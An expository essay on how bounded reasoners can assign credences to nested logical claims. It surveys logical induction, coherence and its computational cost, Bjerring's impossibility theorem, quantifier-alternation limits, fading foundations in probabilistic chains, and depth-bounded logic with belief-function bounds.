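# How bounded reasoners can handle deeply nested logical uncertainty

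## Logical uncertainty and the ways it nests

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a fact that already follows from what a reasoner knows, so more thinking could remove it without any new observation. For example, someone who has the full text of a computer program but no time to run it does not know the program's output, even though the text determines it. A *bounded reasoner*, which has finite time and memory, always has a good deal of this uncertainty because it cannot work out every consequence of what it knows.

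These uncertainties can also nest. One program may need the unknown output of another as its input, a conjecture may combine several unproved claims, and a reasoner may be unsure how sure it is. No separate literature covers how a bounded reasoner should handle deep nesting. The relevant work is spread across agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealised and limited agents), epistemic logic (the logic of knowledge and belief), probability logic, complexity theory (the study of how much computation a problem needs) and the theory of metareasoning, which treats thinking as an activity that uses time and computation.

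### Two ways of not knowing what a machine will do

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses a black box to distinguish logical uncertainty from empirical uncertainty. The box has one chute at the top and two at the bottom. Inside, a Rube Goldberg machine, a needlessly elaborate contraption of levers and ramps, carries a ball from the top chute to one of the bottom two. An observer who does not know which machine the box contains cannot say where the ball will come out. This uncertainty is empirical, and looking inside would help. But the machine may be so intricate that even an observer with the complete blueprint cannot say where the ball will come out. This uncertainty is logical. The observer already knows how the machine is built, so only working through the blueprint will help.

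*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the same contrast with an observer who knows a computer's algorithm but not its output. The input may have come from a coin toss that the observer missed, in which case no amount of thinking in isolation will recover it. Or the computer may be calculating whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, which the observer has never worked out.

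Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks for the 10^100th digit of pi, which nobody has the resources to compute, and notes that the natural response is to give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10. This seems right, even though the digit is not random and mathematicians have not proved that the ten digits occur equally often in pi. Someone who felt almost certain, for no reason, that the digit was a 9 would seem to be reasoning badly. Mathematicians make more sophisticated estimates of the same kind. Before anyone tests a large number N for divisors, a reasonable probability that it is prime is about 1/ln N, or roughly 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100. So some answers to these questions are better than others, even for someone who cannot work out the true one, and a theory of logical uncertainty ought to explain which ones are better.

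In practice, the two kinds of uncertainty occur together. A poker player does not know the opponent's cards, which is empirical uncertainty, and may not have calculated how often one hand beats another, which is logical uncertainty.

### Why standard probability leaves no room for it

A *credence* is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). On the standard view, a rational reasoner's credences obey the laws of probability. Those laws rule out a credence of 1/10 in a claim about a digit of pi, as Garrabrant and colleagues show in a three-line argument. Let D be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7.

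1. If D is true, then "1+1=2" implies D, since a claim that arithmetic alone can prove follows from any premise whatever.
2. If A implies B, the laws of probability require that Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B).
3. So Pr(D) must be at least Pr(1+1=2), which is 1.

If D is false, the same three lines applied to "not D" imply that Pr(D) = 0. Either way, the theory permits only the credence that a reasoner would hold after computing the digit. The theory thus assumes *logical omniscience*, meaning that a reasoner knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs.

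The second line looks like the place to intervene. One could enforce the inequality only after the reasoner has proved that A implies B, and several philosophers and computer scientists have proposed versions of this. But that leaves open what the credences should be before the proof, when a bounded reasoner needs them. For example, if f is a slow program, the claims "f(7) = 0" and "f(7) = 1" cannot both be true, but a reasoner that waited for f to finish before correcting anything could meanwhile hold both with credence 1 and still end up right about each. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore also require that once a reasoner sees that the two claims exclude each other, its credences in them should add up to no more than 1, even while it has no idea what f(7) is.

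This is part of the full standard, called *coherence*. A set of credences is coherent if it is consistent with the laws of probability and with all the logical relations between the claims. Yuan states the standard as three conditions.

- A trivially true claim has probability 1.
- Logically equivalent claims have equal probabilities.
- For any A and B, Pr(A) = Pr(A and B) + Pr(A and not B).

Other familiar rules follow. For instance, if A is trivially true, the third condition reduces to Pr(B) + Pr(not B) = 1. The second condition causes trouble because, given the axioms of arithmetic, every theorem is equivalent to a trivial truth and so must get probability 1, however long its shortest proof.

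A theorem that Yuan credits to the logician Haim Gaifman describes exactly what a coherent reasoner can be unsure of. Logicians call any mathematical structure in which a set of axioms holds a *model* of those axioms, and the axioms of arithmetic have many models besides the familiar whole numbers. Credences that treat the axioms as certain are coherent if and only if some probability distribution over the models makes the credence in each claim equal to the probability that the claim holds in a randomly drawn model. A claim that the axioms neither prove nor refute holds in some models and fails in others, so a coherent reasoner can give it a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Digits of pi and outputs of terminating programs are the same in every model, so a coherent reasoner must be certain of them even before computing them.

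Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that logical uncertainty affects ordinary empirical reasoning as well as bets on mathematics. An agent might know the true laws of physics and the exact starting state of its world, yet be able to work out only very roughly what follows from them. Testing a hypothesis against data also requires knowing how probable the hypothesis makes the data, so a scientist who cannot derive a theory's predictions does not know how much an observation supports the theory. Demski and Garrabrant compare probability to a pair of scales with possible worlds as the weights, and logic to a tree that grows from its axioms and never finishes growing. Until the relevant consequences have been derived, nobody knows which side of the scales a world belongs on.

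### A short history

Garrabrant and colleagues trace the joint study of logic and probability back to Bernoulli and Boole. They trace the recognition that coherence presupposes omniscience back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1950 also proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, developed the notion of coherence that most later work uses. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking looked for weaker versions of coherence and of the betting argument for it, which holds that a rational person never accepts a set of bets that is sure to lose money. Garrabrant and colleagues find his methods unsatisfactory but close in spirit to their own. The subject gained new readers around 2015, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of safe artificial intelligence, included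 logical uncertainty in its technical research agenda. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a companion paper on the topic, no satisfactory theory yet existed, and the paper itself lists open questions. Soares and Fallenstein, who wrote the agenda, thought the topic important because an artificial agent meets logical uncertainty whenever it considers what a plan would lead to or what a piece of software would do if run. Their hardest case is an agent that designs a more intelligent successor. The agent cannot check in advance what the successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would be no smarter than the agent. It has to judge a program that it has not run and in some sense cannot run. MIRI's researchers did not expect practical advanced AI to be logic-based, but they expected any general AI to need to manage uncertainty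 under heavy limits on deduction, and they used logic because its sentences are a clean setting in which to study that problem.

### Compound, chained and higher-order claims

Each example so far has involved a single unresolved fact; the next involves several. Suppose the slow program f takes a whole number and returns a digit from 0 to 9, and a second slow program g takes a digit and returns 0 or 1. The reasoner has the source code of both programs, has run neither on the relevant inputs, and wants a credence that g(f(7)) = 1. Claims about f and g can acquire layers in three ways, and *depth* means the number of layers of whichever kind is being discussed.

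A *compound claim* joins simpler unresolved claims with "and", "or", "not" or quantifiers such as "for every", as in "f(7) is even and f(8) is even". Giving each half a credence of 0.5 does not determine the credence in the whole. If the two outputs are unrelated, 0.25 is sensible. If the text of f guarantees that f(7) and f(8) are both even or both odd, the credence should be 0.5, and if it guarantees that exactly one is even, the credence should be 0. The credence in a compound claim therefore depends on the logical relations between its parts, and the reasoner may be as unsure of those relations as of the parts. Depth grows as compounds are placed inside larger compounds, as in "for every n below 1,000 there is an m such that f(n) = f(m) and g(f(m)) = 1".

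In a *chained claim* the input of one computation is the unresolved result of another. "g(f(7)) = 1" is a chained claim of depth two, and a third program h that takes g's output would make "h(g(f(7))) = 1" a chained claim of depth three. The textbook way to get a credence for the two-link chain is to go through the possible values y of the middle result:

Pr(g(f(7)) = 1) = the sum, over y from 0 to 9, of Pr(f(7) = y) × Pr(g(y) = 1, given that f(7) = y).

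This would be easy if g were fast. Suppose g returned 1 only for the prime digits 2, 3, 5 and 7, and the reasoner thought all ten values of f(7) equally likely. Its credence that g(f(7)) = 1 would then be 4/10. But g is slow too, so each of the ten terms involves a value of g that the reasoner doesn't know, and nine of those values are for inputs that g will never receive from f(7). The reasoner also cannot assume that its credences about g are the same whichever value of f(7) it conditions on. If the two programs share code, learning that f(7) = 3 might be evidence about g(3).

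Since f(7) has just one value, nine of the ten suppositions "f(7) = y" in that sum are logically impossible. To reason through a chain, the reasoner has to consider what would follow from each supposition without knowing which ones are impossible. Soares and Fallenstein call these "impossible possibilities". They suggest that a limited reasoner can treat any assignment of true and false to sentences as a possibility if it looks consistent so far, provided the reasoner discards it as soon as a contradiction turns up.

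A *higher-order claim* is about the beliefs or probabilities of a reasoner, which may be the same reasoner that is considering the claim. An example is "My credence that g(f(7)) = 1 is above 0.35". A reasoner can sometimes just look up its own credence, but a credence is the output of a procedure, and if the reasoner hasn't finished running that procedure, its credence is as unknown to it as f(7). The same goes for the credence it will hold after another hour of thought, or the credence of somebody else who has read the same two programs. A second layer gives "I am at least 90% sure that my credence is above 0.35", and a third can be added in the same way. Garrabrant and colleagues doubt that a good reasoner should keep adding layers indefinitely, because a person may know something without knowing that she knows it, and it is not clear where the recursion should end. Higher-order claims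 also differ from the others because a reasoner may change its credence by thinking about it, while no amount of thought changes the value of f(7).

Real questions mix these three kinds of nesting. For example, an engineer might ask whether a program will still be reliable after two planned revisions, and how far to trust the tests that indicate it will. This question involves a chain, a compound and somebody's beliefs.

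To handle arbitrarily deep nesting, a reasoner needs one method that works for any number of layers. Separate rules for estimating g(f(7)) and h(g(f(7))) would not be enough, however good they were, because somebody would have to devise another rule when a fourth program arrived. At every depth, the method has to supply a credence that makes good use of whatever the reasoner has worked out, within the time and memory available. The reasoner does not have to get deep claims right. For the 10^100th digit of pi, the best available answer is to give each possible digit a probability of 1/10, and for a long enough chain of opaque programs the best available answer may be just as uninformative.

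## Why depth makes the problem hard

### Parts whose dependence is unknown

Suppose a mathematician has a proof that rests on ten lemmas, or intermediate results. She has not fully checked any of them, and her credence in each is 0.95. The proof works only if all ten lemmas are true, and her separate credences do little to determine how confident she should be that they all are.

Each lemma has a 0.05 chance of being false. If no two of them can be false together, these chances add up to 0.5, which leaves a 0.5 chance that all ten are true. If the lemmas stand or fall together, perhaps because they all use the same doubtful definition, the chance is 0.95. If they are independent, it is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. In general, for n claims with credences p1 to pn:

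max(0, p1 + … + pn − (n − 1)) ≤ Pr(all n claims are true) ≤ the smallest of p1, …, pn.

Both ends of this range can occur, so no rule that uses only the separate credences can narrow it. If the mathematician is 95% sure of each of twenty lemmas, the chance that all of them are true lies anywhere between 0, where the proof is certain to fail, and 0.95. Independence would give about 0.36. Similarly, if each of twenty claims joined by "or" has a credence of 0.05, the chance that at least one is true lies anywhere between 0.05 and 1.

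Knowing how each pair of parts is related is not always enough to determine the probability that all the parts are true. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and let A be "the first coin landed heads", B "the second coin landed heads" and C "the coins differ". Any two of these claims are independent, but the three cannot all be true. If C is instead "the coins match", any two are still independent, but all three are true with probability 1/4. If the three claims were fully independent, each with probability 1/2, they would all be true with probability 1/8.

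A reasoner could accept ranges instead of single numbers and work them out layer by layer, from the simplest parts up to the whole, but this loses information. If A has a credence of 0.5, so does "not A", and the layer-by-layer rule gives "A or not A" a range from 0.5 to 1, even though it is certainly true. This happens because the rule doesn't take into account that one part is the negation of the other. In a deep compound, the same simple claim may appear in many places, and the rule treats each appearance as a separate claim. Avoiding this loss altogether requires a probability for every combination of true and false among the simple claims, which means 1,024 probabilities for ten claims and 1,048,576 for twenty.

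### The cost of checking coherence

A less ambitious aim is to check that one's existing credences are coherent. Logicians call this problem *probabilistic satisfiability*. *A Geometric Presentation of Probabilistic Satisfiability* (2010) dates its formal statement to the 1980s. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) sets out Nilsson's 1986 version, which uses a table with a row for each claim and a column for each assignment of true or false to the claims' simple parts. An entry is 1 if the assignment makes the claim true and 0 otherwise. The credences are coherent if the columns can be given nonnegative weights that add up to 1 and, in each row, the weights of the columns marked 1 add up to the credence in that claim.

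For example, credences of 0.6 in A, 0.7 in B and 0.2 in "A and B" are incoherent. They give weight 0.2 to the case where both are true, 0.4 to A alone and 0.5 to B alone. These add up to 1.1, so the case where neither is true would need a weight of −0.1. A bettor who trusted these credences would also accept trades that are certain to lose money. Suppose a ticket on a claim pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. The bettor would think it fair to buy a ticket on A for 0.6 and one on B for 0.7, and to sell one on "A and B" for 0.2, at a net cost of 1.1. Together, the three tickets bring in 1 if at least one of A and B is true and nothing otherwise, so the bettor loses at least 0.1.

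With two simple claims the table has four columns, but with n claims it has 2^n, which is too many to write out when n is a hundred. Probabilistic satisfiability is *NP-complete*, which means that a short certificate can confirm a "yes" answer quickly, and that a fast method for finding the answer would also give a fast method for thousands of other problems for which decades of work have found none. Most complexity theorists think that no such method exists. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022), which translates a question about strategic games into this problem, gives both halves of the NP-completeness proof.

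- Membership in NP looks doubtful at first, because a solution seems to need 2^n weights. But by a theorem of Carathéodory about weighted averages, if k credences are coherent then some solution uses at most k + 1 columns. Those columns and their weights are a short certificate.
- To see that the problem is hard, set every credence to 1. The question is then whether all the claims can be true together, which is ordinary propositional satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem.

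*The Complexity of Satisfiability in Non-Iterated and Iterated Probabilistic Logics* (2017) uses the same approach for a logic whose formulas themselves state probabilities. If such a formula can be true, a certain system of linear equations has a solution, which gives a small model of the formula. Replacing exact probabilities with upper limits does not help, since *A Logic for Reasoning about Upper Probabilities* (2014) finds that satisfiability is NP-complete for those limits too.

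These results concern the worst case. Solvers for probabilistic satisfiability exist, and a reasoner whose claims are mostly unrelated may never encounter a hard instance. But we should expect hard instances when deeply nested claims reuse their parts.

Assuming that the simple claims are independent would settle the probabilities of compound claims, but calculating them could still take a lot of computation. If each simple claim appears only once in a compound, the reasoner can work from the simplest parts outward, multiplying probabilities at each step. If claims recur, it has to count the combinations of truth values that make the compound true. For example, when every simple claim has an independent 0.5 chance of being true, the credence in a compound is the fraction of the 2^n combinations that make it true. One such combination is enough to prove that this fraction is not 0, but nobody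 knows of an equally short proof that it is, say, 0.37. For some kinds of compound, it is easy to determine whether any combination makes the compound true but still hard to count how many do.

Alternating quantifiers make the problem harder still, even when everything is finite. Consider the claim "for every setting of the first program there is a setting of the second under which the two run without error". One good pair of settings doesn't prove it, because each of perhaps 2^n settings of the first program needs a suitable setting of the second. Each further alternation appears to add difficulty, and with no limit on their number the problem becomes *PSPACE-complete*, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. *Complexity of Łukasiewicz Modal Probabilistic Logics* (2025) gives the same complexity class for a logic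 that combines statements of probability with nested "necessarily" operators. A moderate amount of memory is enough there because the models have bounded depth and the system of inequalities at each point has a moderate size.

### Easy steps that add up to omniscience

Given these costs, a reasoner that gets all the easy logic right and leaves the hard logic undone is an attractive compromise, but it is hard to define. It would never believe "it is raining and it is not raining", but it might well believe a false conjecture that took centuries to refute. The philosopher David Lewis wanted a distinction of this kind between blatant and subtle impossibilities, and admitted in a letter that he didn't understand how to draw it. Bjerring proved in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* that one natural way of drawing it cannot work.

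The proof uses a standard model of knowledge based on worlds. A *world* is a set of sentences that describes one way things might be, and a reasoner knows a sentence if it belongs to every world the reasoner has not ruled out. An inconsistency is blatant if a single inference step is enough to derive a sentence and its negation, and subtle if more steps are needed. Ideally, the collection of worlds would meet three conditions.

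1. Some worlds are impossible. If every world were consistent, every logical truth would belong to all of them, and the reasoner would be logically omniscient.
2. Every world is complete, which means that for any sentence A it contains either A or "not A".
3. No world contains a blatant inconsistency, since a competent reasoner would have ruled that world out.

Bjerring proved that no collection of worlds meets all three conditions. For example, the sentences "A", "B", "if A, then if B then C" and "not C" are inconsistent, but only subtly, because deriving C takes two steps. Any complete world that contains these four is blatantly inconsistent, because it must also contain either "if B then C" or its negation. If it contains "if B then C", then one step from B gives C, which contradicts "not C". If it contains the negation, then one step from A gives "if B then C", which contradicts the negation.

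The same thing happens however long the refutation is. In any complete world with no blatant inconsistency, we can call a simple sentence true if it belongs to the world, then work up to longer sentences. If "not A" belongs to the world, A does not, since the pair would be a blatant inconsistency. If "if A then B" belongs to it, the world cannot also contain both A and "not B", since one step would expose the contradiction. A similar argument covers negated conditionals. Every sentence in the world is therefore true under this assignment, so the world is consistent. This means that removing the blatantly impossible worlds removes every impossible world and makes the reasoner logically omniscient.

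Bjerring proves this for propositional logic, which has no quantifiers, and expects similar results for stronger logics. Allowing the reasoner a few steps instead of one doesn't help, because a single step already causes the problem.

Completeness is the least plausible of the three conditions. A complete world settles every sentence, including every intermediate line of every possible refutation, and no bounded reasoner considers possibilities in that much detail. The "impossible possibilities" of Soares and Fallenstein, which a reasoner keeps until it notices a contradiction, need not be complete. Bjerring agrees that incomplete worlds are the most promising way out, but asks how incomplete they may be. For example, a world that contains "A and B" but neither A nor B does not look like a real possibility to anyone who understands "and". Later logics avoid the collapse by counting inference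 steps explicitly. The theorem also considers only the length of a refutation, not the time it takes to find. A complete world contains infinitely many sentences, and a reasoner could search for a long time before it found the three that conflict. So a reasoner can correct every blatant inconsistency it notices and still be far from omniscient, but only if it misses some.

A reasoner that uses credences might soften the demand by letting each easy inference lose a little confidence. Suppose its credence in a conclusion may be up to 0.05 lower than its credence in the premise. This avoids omniscience, but the permitted losses add up. After twenty steps, a reasoner with credence 1 in the first premise may have any credence in the last conclusion, even 0.

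### Quantifiers over infinitely many cases

Finite problems can always be solved with enough computation, though they may need a very large amount. When "for every" and "there is" range over all the whole numbers, some of what we would want a reasoner to do becomes impossible.

Logicians rank claims of arithmetic by how often the quantifiers "for every" and "there is" alternate. The lowest-ranked claims are those a finite computation can check, such as "f(7) is even" when f is sure to finish. A *Π1 claim* puts "for every x" in front of such a check. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, is a Π1 claim. One counterexample would refute it, but no number of successful checks would prove it. A *Π2 claim* has the form "for every x there is a y". The twin prime conjecture, for example, states that for every number x there is a larger prime y such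 that y + 2 is also prime. Checking cases can't even confirm a counterexample to this conjecture, because a counterexample would be an x for which every y is unsuitable, and that is another Π1 claim.

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) point out in *Inductive Coherence* that no program can compute the credences of a coherent reasoner in claims of this language. Suppose some program could estimate any such credence to within 1/4. Then we could write another program, d, that uses it to estimate the credence that d itself will output 0, and outputs 1 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Since d finishes, its output follows from arithmetic, so the coherent credence must be exactly 1 if d outputs 0 and exactly 0 if d outputs 1. In either case the estimate is off by at least 1/2, which contradicts the assumption that it is within 1/4.

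A program can achieve the weaker aim of revising its credences so that they approach coherent ones in the limit. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, describe a construction that goes through all the sentences in order and accepts each one unless the sentences already accepted refute it, in which case it accepts the negation. Giving every accepted sentence a credence of 1 and every other sentence 0 is coherent, and mixing several such assignments gives credences in between. The construction is not itself a program, because no program can decide in general whether some sentences refute another. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) makes the same point about its own sentence-by-sentence procedure. But a program can guess which sentences are accepted and revise its guesses whenever it finds a new refutation. Its guess about each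 sentence is eventually right and stays right.

At no stage of this process can the reasoner tell how close its current credence is to its limit, or even whether it is too high or too low. Mercier and colleagues conclude that such credences are as useless to finite beings as ones that no formula of arithmetic could define. Garrabrant and colleagues note in *Inductive Coherence* that a reasoner can also be coherent in the limit if it waits for the slow program f to finish and holds arbitrary credences until then.

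One might at least want the limits to be sensible. A reasoner should arguably grow more confident of Goldbach's conjecture as it checks more numbers without finding an exception. In 2013, Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed what a reasoner must give up to meet this requirement, in a research workshop report published by MIRI in 2014. Their argument needs three assumptions about the method that assigns the credences.

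- A program computes its credences stage by stage, and its credence in each claim approaches a limit.
- The limits are coherent.
- Every true Π1 claim has a limit of 1.

Any such method comes to believe every true "for every x" claim, but it must then give some short, true Π2 claims ("for every x there is a y") probabilities that converge to limits arbitrarily close to 0.

This can happen with a sentence about the method itself. Let S be the sentence "for every stage x there is a later stage y at which the method's credence in S is below 1/100". Logicians have a standard way to build self-referential sentences like S. S is a Π2 claim because a computation can check the credence at any one stage.

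1. Suppose S is false. Then after some particular stage the method's credence in S never falls below 1/100.
2. That fact is a true Π1 claim, so by assumption the method's credence in it approaches 1. Since it implies "not S", coherence requires the limit for S to be 0.
3. But then the credence in S does fall below 1/100, which contradicts the first step. So S is true.
4. Since S is true, the credence in S falls below 1/100 again and again. It also approaches a limit, and that limit can be no higher than 1/100.

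Any other positive number could replace 1/100, which is why the limits can be as low as one likes.

S is an artificial sentence. The theorem does not imply that a method of this kind would disbelieve the twin prime conjecture, and it implies nothing about credences at a particular finite stage. It matters for nesting because it shows that a policy which looks right for one quantifier leads to confident error when there are two. To avoid this error, a method that computes convergent, coherent credences must keep some permanent doubt about at least one true Π1 claim. That is uncomfortable, but it seems better than disbelieving truths.

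A natural way to extend the good behaviour to every level is to impose the *Gaifman condition*. It requires the credence in "there is an x with property P" to be the limit of the credences in "0 has P", "0 or 1 has P", "0, 1 or 2 has P" and so on, since x must be a whole number. Mercier and colleagues show that this condition and coherence together force every credence in an arithmetical claim to be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Their proof goes one level at a time. If a "there is an x" claim is true and each case can be checked, the claim can be proved from an example, so its credence is 1. If it is false, every case can be refuted, so each of the longer and longer "or" claims has credence 0, and so does their limit. The credences in the matching "for every" claims follow by negation, and the same reasoning then applies at the next level up. By a theorem of Tarski, no formula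 of arithmetic defines the set of all arithmetical truths, so no program can compute these credences, even in the limit.

Limiting the depth helps in principle. Arithmetic can define truth for claims with any fixed number of quantifier alternations, though no single definition covers every number. But defining truth doesn't necessarily provide a way to compute credences. Under the Gaifman condition, credences are computable only for claims in which every quantifier has a finite bound. Mercier and colleagues reject that restriction as too severe for a language meant to express scientific hypotheses.

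### Chains in which deep facts fade

Each added layer has made the problem harder so far, but added layers can make a reasoner's credence more stable when one claim supports another without guaranteeing it.

In *Fading Foundations*, Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017) study long chains of reasons. In one example, a person believes that a poisonous snake is under the bed because a neighbour has reported an escape. The neighbour relies on a text message from the police, the head of police relies on the director of the zoo, and the director relies on the curator of the reptile house. Philosophers have worried since antiquity that such a chain justifies nothing unless it ends in something secure. Atkinson and Peijnenburg argue that if the support is probabilistic, the far end matters less as the chain gets longer.

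The arithmetic is short. Suppose that at each link the upper claim A has a probability of 0.9 if the lower claim B is true, and 0.2 if B is false. Then:

Pr(A) = 0.9 × Pr(B) + 0.2 × (1 − Pr(B)) = 0.2 + 0.7 × Pr(B).

A change in the credence in B therefore changes the credence in A by only 0.7 times as much. After two layers, 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the change is left, and after ten layers, 0.7^10, or about 3%. Whatever the credence at the bottom, the credence at the top approaches 2/3 as the chain grows, which is the only value the formula leaves unchanged. The table compares the chain with the mathematician's lemmas. For the chain, the lower figure is the top credence when the bottom claim has credence 0, and the higher figure is the top credence when it has credence 1.

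| Number of lemmas or links | All lemmas true, each at 0.95 | Top of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.20 to 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.75 to 0.95 | 0.55 to 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.50 to 0.95 | 0.65 to 0.68 |
| 20 | 0 to 0.95 | 0.67 |

This calculation applies the ordinary rule for averaging over "B" and "not B" at each link, so the claims in the chain need not be independent. It assumes that the reasoner knows the two conditional probabilities, and that they stay the same when its credence in the bottom claim changes. Treating 3% as the effect of actually learning the bottom claim also requires assuming that each claim affects those above it only through the links in between.

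Fading also depends on the gap between the two conditional probabilities, which here is 0.7. If the lower claim guaranteed the upper one and its falsity ruled the upper one out, the gap would be 1 and nothing would fade. Gaps below 1 can also preserve some influence if they approach 1 quickly enough along the chain. With gaps of 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, the deepest claim keeps more than half its influence however long the chain becomes. Atkinson and Peijnenburg therefore distinguish the usual class of chains, in which the influence fades away, from an exceptional class, in which some of it remains. They also find that foundations fade in networks that branch in many directions. The same mathematics bears on Hume's regress of doubts about one's own reliability.

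A stable credence can still be inaccurate. The value 2/3 depends only on the numbers 0.9 and 0.2, and errors in those numbers do not fade if every link repeats them. If the true figure were 0.95 instead of 0.9, the top credence would approach 0.8, and if it were 0.85, about 0.57. An error of 0.05 in every link therefore shifts the result by around 0.1, while complete ignorance about the bottom claim shifts it by less than 0.03 in a chain of ten links.

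The mathematician's proof is also a kind of chain, but its second conditional probability is always 0 because if any of the first nine lemmas is false, the proof fails even if the tenth is true. If the lemmas are independent, each layer multiplies the credence by 0.95, so it falls towards 0. The snake report is less fragile because its upper claim may be true even if the lower one is false. When the dependence between the lemmas is unknown, we can't rely on the factor of 0.95 either, so the range of possible credences for the proof widens, while the range for the snake report narrows.

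Depth therefore amplifies uncertainty in long conjunctions whose parts depend on one another in unknown ways, and dampens it in chains of partial support whose links the reasoner can estimate. Depth has neither effect when each step strictly depends on the one before. In a chain of programs that each swap 0 and 1, the last output depends on the first input as completely after a hundred programs as after one. Alternating quantifiers are harder than any of these cases, because past the first level even unlimited checking of individual cases may leave a reasoner confident of something false. In the lemma and snake report examples, a reasoner with a spare hour would usually do better to study how the parts are connected than to refine its credence in the deepest one.

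## Grading beliefs by the number of inference steps

Bjerring's theorem rules out a reasoner that has made every easy inference but is not omniscient. Several logicians have responded by attaching a number k to each belief. This *belief level* is the amount of inference the reasoner could use to reach the belief. A reasoner may believe a claim at level 3 but not at level 2, and it moves up a level only by doing more work. Belief levels differ from the depth of a claim, since a claim with fifty layers may follow in one step and a short claim may need fifty steps.

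The slow programs f and g are a small test case. Let p be "f(7) is even" and q be "g(f(7)) = 1". The reasoner has not run f, but it has read g's code and found that g returns 1 for every odd digit, which gives "p or q". It has also found that g returns 1 for every even digit, which gives "not p or q". Together these two sentences imply q, but neither does alone, so the reasoner has to combine them before it can believe q.

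### Splitting into cases

D'Agostino, Finger and Gabbay developed *depth-bounded logic* in 2013. Baldi and Hosni (2022), in *A Logic-Based Tractable Approximation of Probability*, explain that it separates the information a reasoner actually holds from information it only supposes for the sake of argument. At level 0 the reasoner supposes nothing. It applies simple rules to what it holds, such as inferring A from "A and B", or B from "A or B" and "not A". At level 1 it may pick a claim, suppose first that the claim is true and then that it is false, and keep whatever follows at level 0 in both cases. Higher levels allow such splits inside other splits:

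C follows at level k if, for some claim B, C follows at level k − 1 whether B or "not B" is added to the premises.

B has to be a part of the premises or of C, which keeps the list of candidates short.

In the test case, the reasoner cannot derive q at level 0, because no rule lets it infer anything from "p or q" without "not p" or "not q". At level 1, it can split on p. If p is true, "not p or q" gives q, and if p is false, "p or q" gives q. Since q follows either way, the reasoner believes it at level 1 without learning whether f(7) is even.

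More premises can push the same conclusion higher. Let r be another unresolved claim, and suppose the reasoner has only these four sentences:

- "p or r or q"
- "p or not r or q"
- "not p or r or q"
- "not p or not r or q"

They also imply q, but after splitting on p alone, the reasoner is in the same position as before, with r in place of p. It needs a second split inside the first, so q first follows at level 2. Every classical consequence follows at some level, and for any fixed k, a computer can check in polynomial time whether a conclusion follows at level k.

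People find even one case split hard when nothing prompts them to make it. Baldi and Hosni cite a puzzle by the computer scientist Hector Levesque in which Jack, who is married, looks at Anne, and Anne looks at George, who is unmarried. When asked whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one, over 80% of experimental subjects answer wrongly, most of them saying that it can't be determined. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. This makes the line between levels 0 and 1 look psychologically real, though one puzzle doesn't establish that people usually reason at level 0.

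Depth-bounded logic avoids Bjerring's result by giving up completeness. A reasoner can hold "p or q" without holding either p or q individually. For example, someone who sees the login error "wrong username or password" knows that at least one is wrong, but not which. Even "p or not p" does not follow from no information at level 0, because deriving it takes one split.

### From case splits to bounds on probability

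In *Depth-bounded Belief functions*, Baldi and Hosni (2020) combine this logic with Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to standard probability. In Dempster–Shafer theory, a reasoner spreads a total weight of 1 over pieces of information rather than over complete descriptions of the world. Each claim then has a lower bound, the total weight of the pieces from which it follows, and an upper bound, the total weight of the pieces from which its negation does not follow. Baldi and Hosni replace "follows" with "follows at level k".

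Suppose the reasoner has two conflicting copies of g's code. It gives weight 0.6 to the copy described above, in which g always returns 1. It gives 0.3 to a copy in which g always returns 0, which supplies "p or not q" and "not p or not q", and assigns the remaining 0.1 to having no information. At level 0, neither q nor "not q" follows from either copy, so the bounds on q are 0 and 1. At level 1, q follows from the first copy and "not q" from the second, so the bounds tighten to 0.6 and 0.7.

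Baldi and Hosni prove that as k rises the lower bound never falls and the upper bound never rises, provided that no piece of information turns out to contradict itself at a higher level. Without this condition the bounds can loosen. Suppose a reasoner puts half the weight on a piece of information that contains q and a contradiction the reasoner can't detect until level 1, and the other half on no information. The lower bound on q is 0.5 at level 0, but at level 1 the reasoner has to move the weight off the contradictory piece, and the bound drops to 0.

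Level 0 also depends on wording to a degree that is hard to defend. If a reasoner puts a weight of 0.8 on "p or q" and the remaining 0.2 on no information, its lower bound is 0.8 for "p or q" but 0 for "q or p". Allowing one case split raises the second bound to 0.8.

The gap between 0.6 and 0.7 comes from the 0.1 that the reasoner put on having no information, so more inference will not close it. These bounds converge to an ordinary Dempster–Shafer belief function, which need not be a probability. To reach a probability, the reasoner also has to assign weights to its suppositions. Baldi, D'Agostino and Hosni gave a first version of this in *Depth-Bounded Approximations of Probability* (2020), and Baldi and Hosni replaced that version with a more general one in 2022. Whenever the reasoner splits a piece of information into a case where B is true and a case where B is false, it now divides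 that piece's weight between the two cases.

Baldi and Hosni's main illustration is an urn problem made famous by Daniel Ellsberg. One third of the balls are red, and the others are yellow or green in unknown proportions. At level 0, the bounds on drawing a yellow ball are 0 and 2/3. At level 1, the reasoner splits "yellow or green" into its two cases and has to divide the 2/3 between them. The symmetry of the problem may lead it to give 1/3 to each, which makes both bounds on yellow 1/3, but they note that other splits are possible. Giving 1/2 to yellow and 1/6 to green would make the bounds just as tight. So when the bounds on a probability narrow in this version, the reasoner may have worked something out, as with the two copies of g's code, or it may only have made a judgement that its information did not settle, as with the urn.

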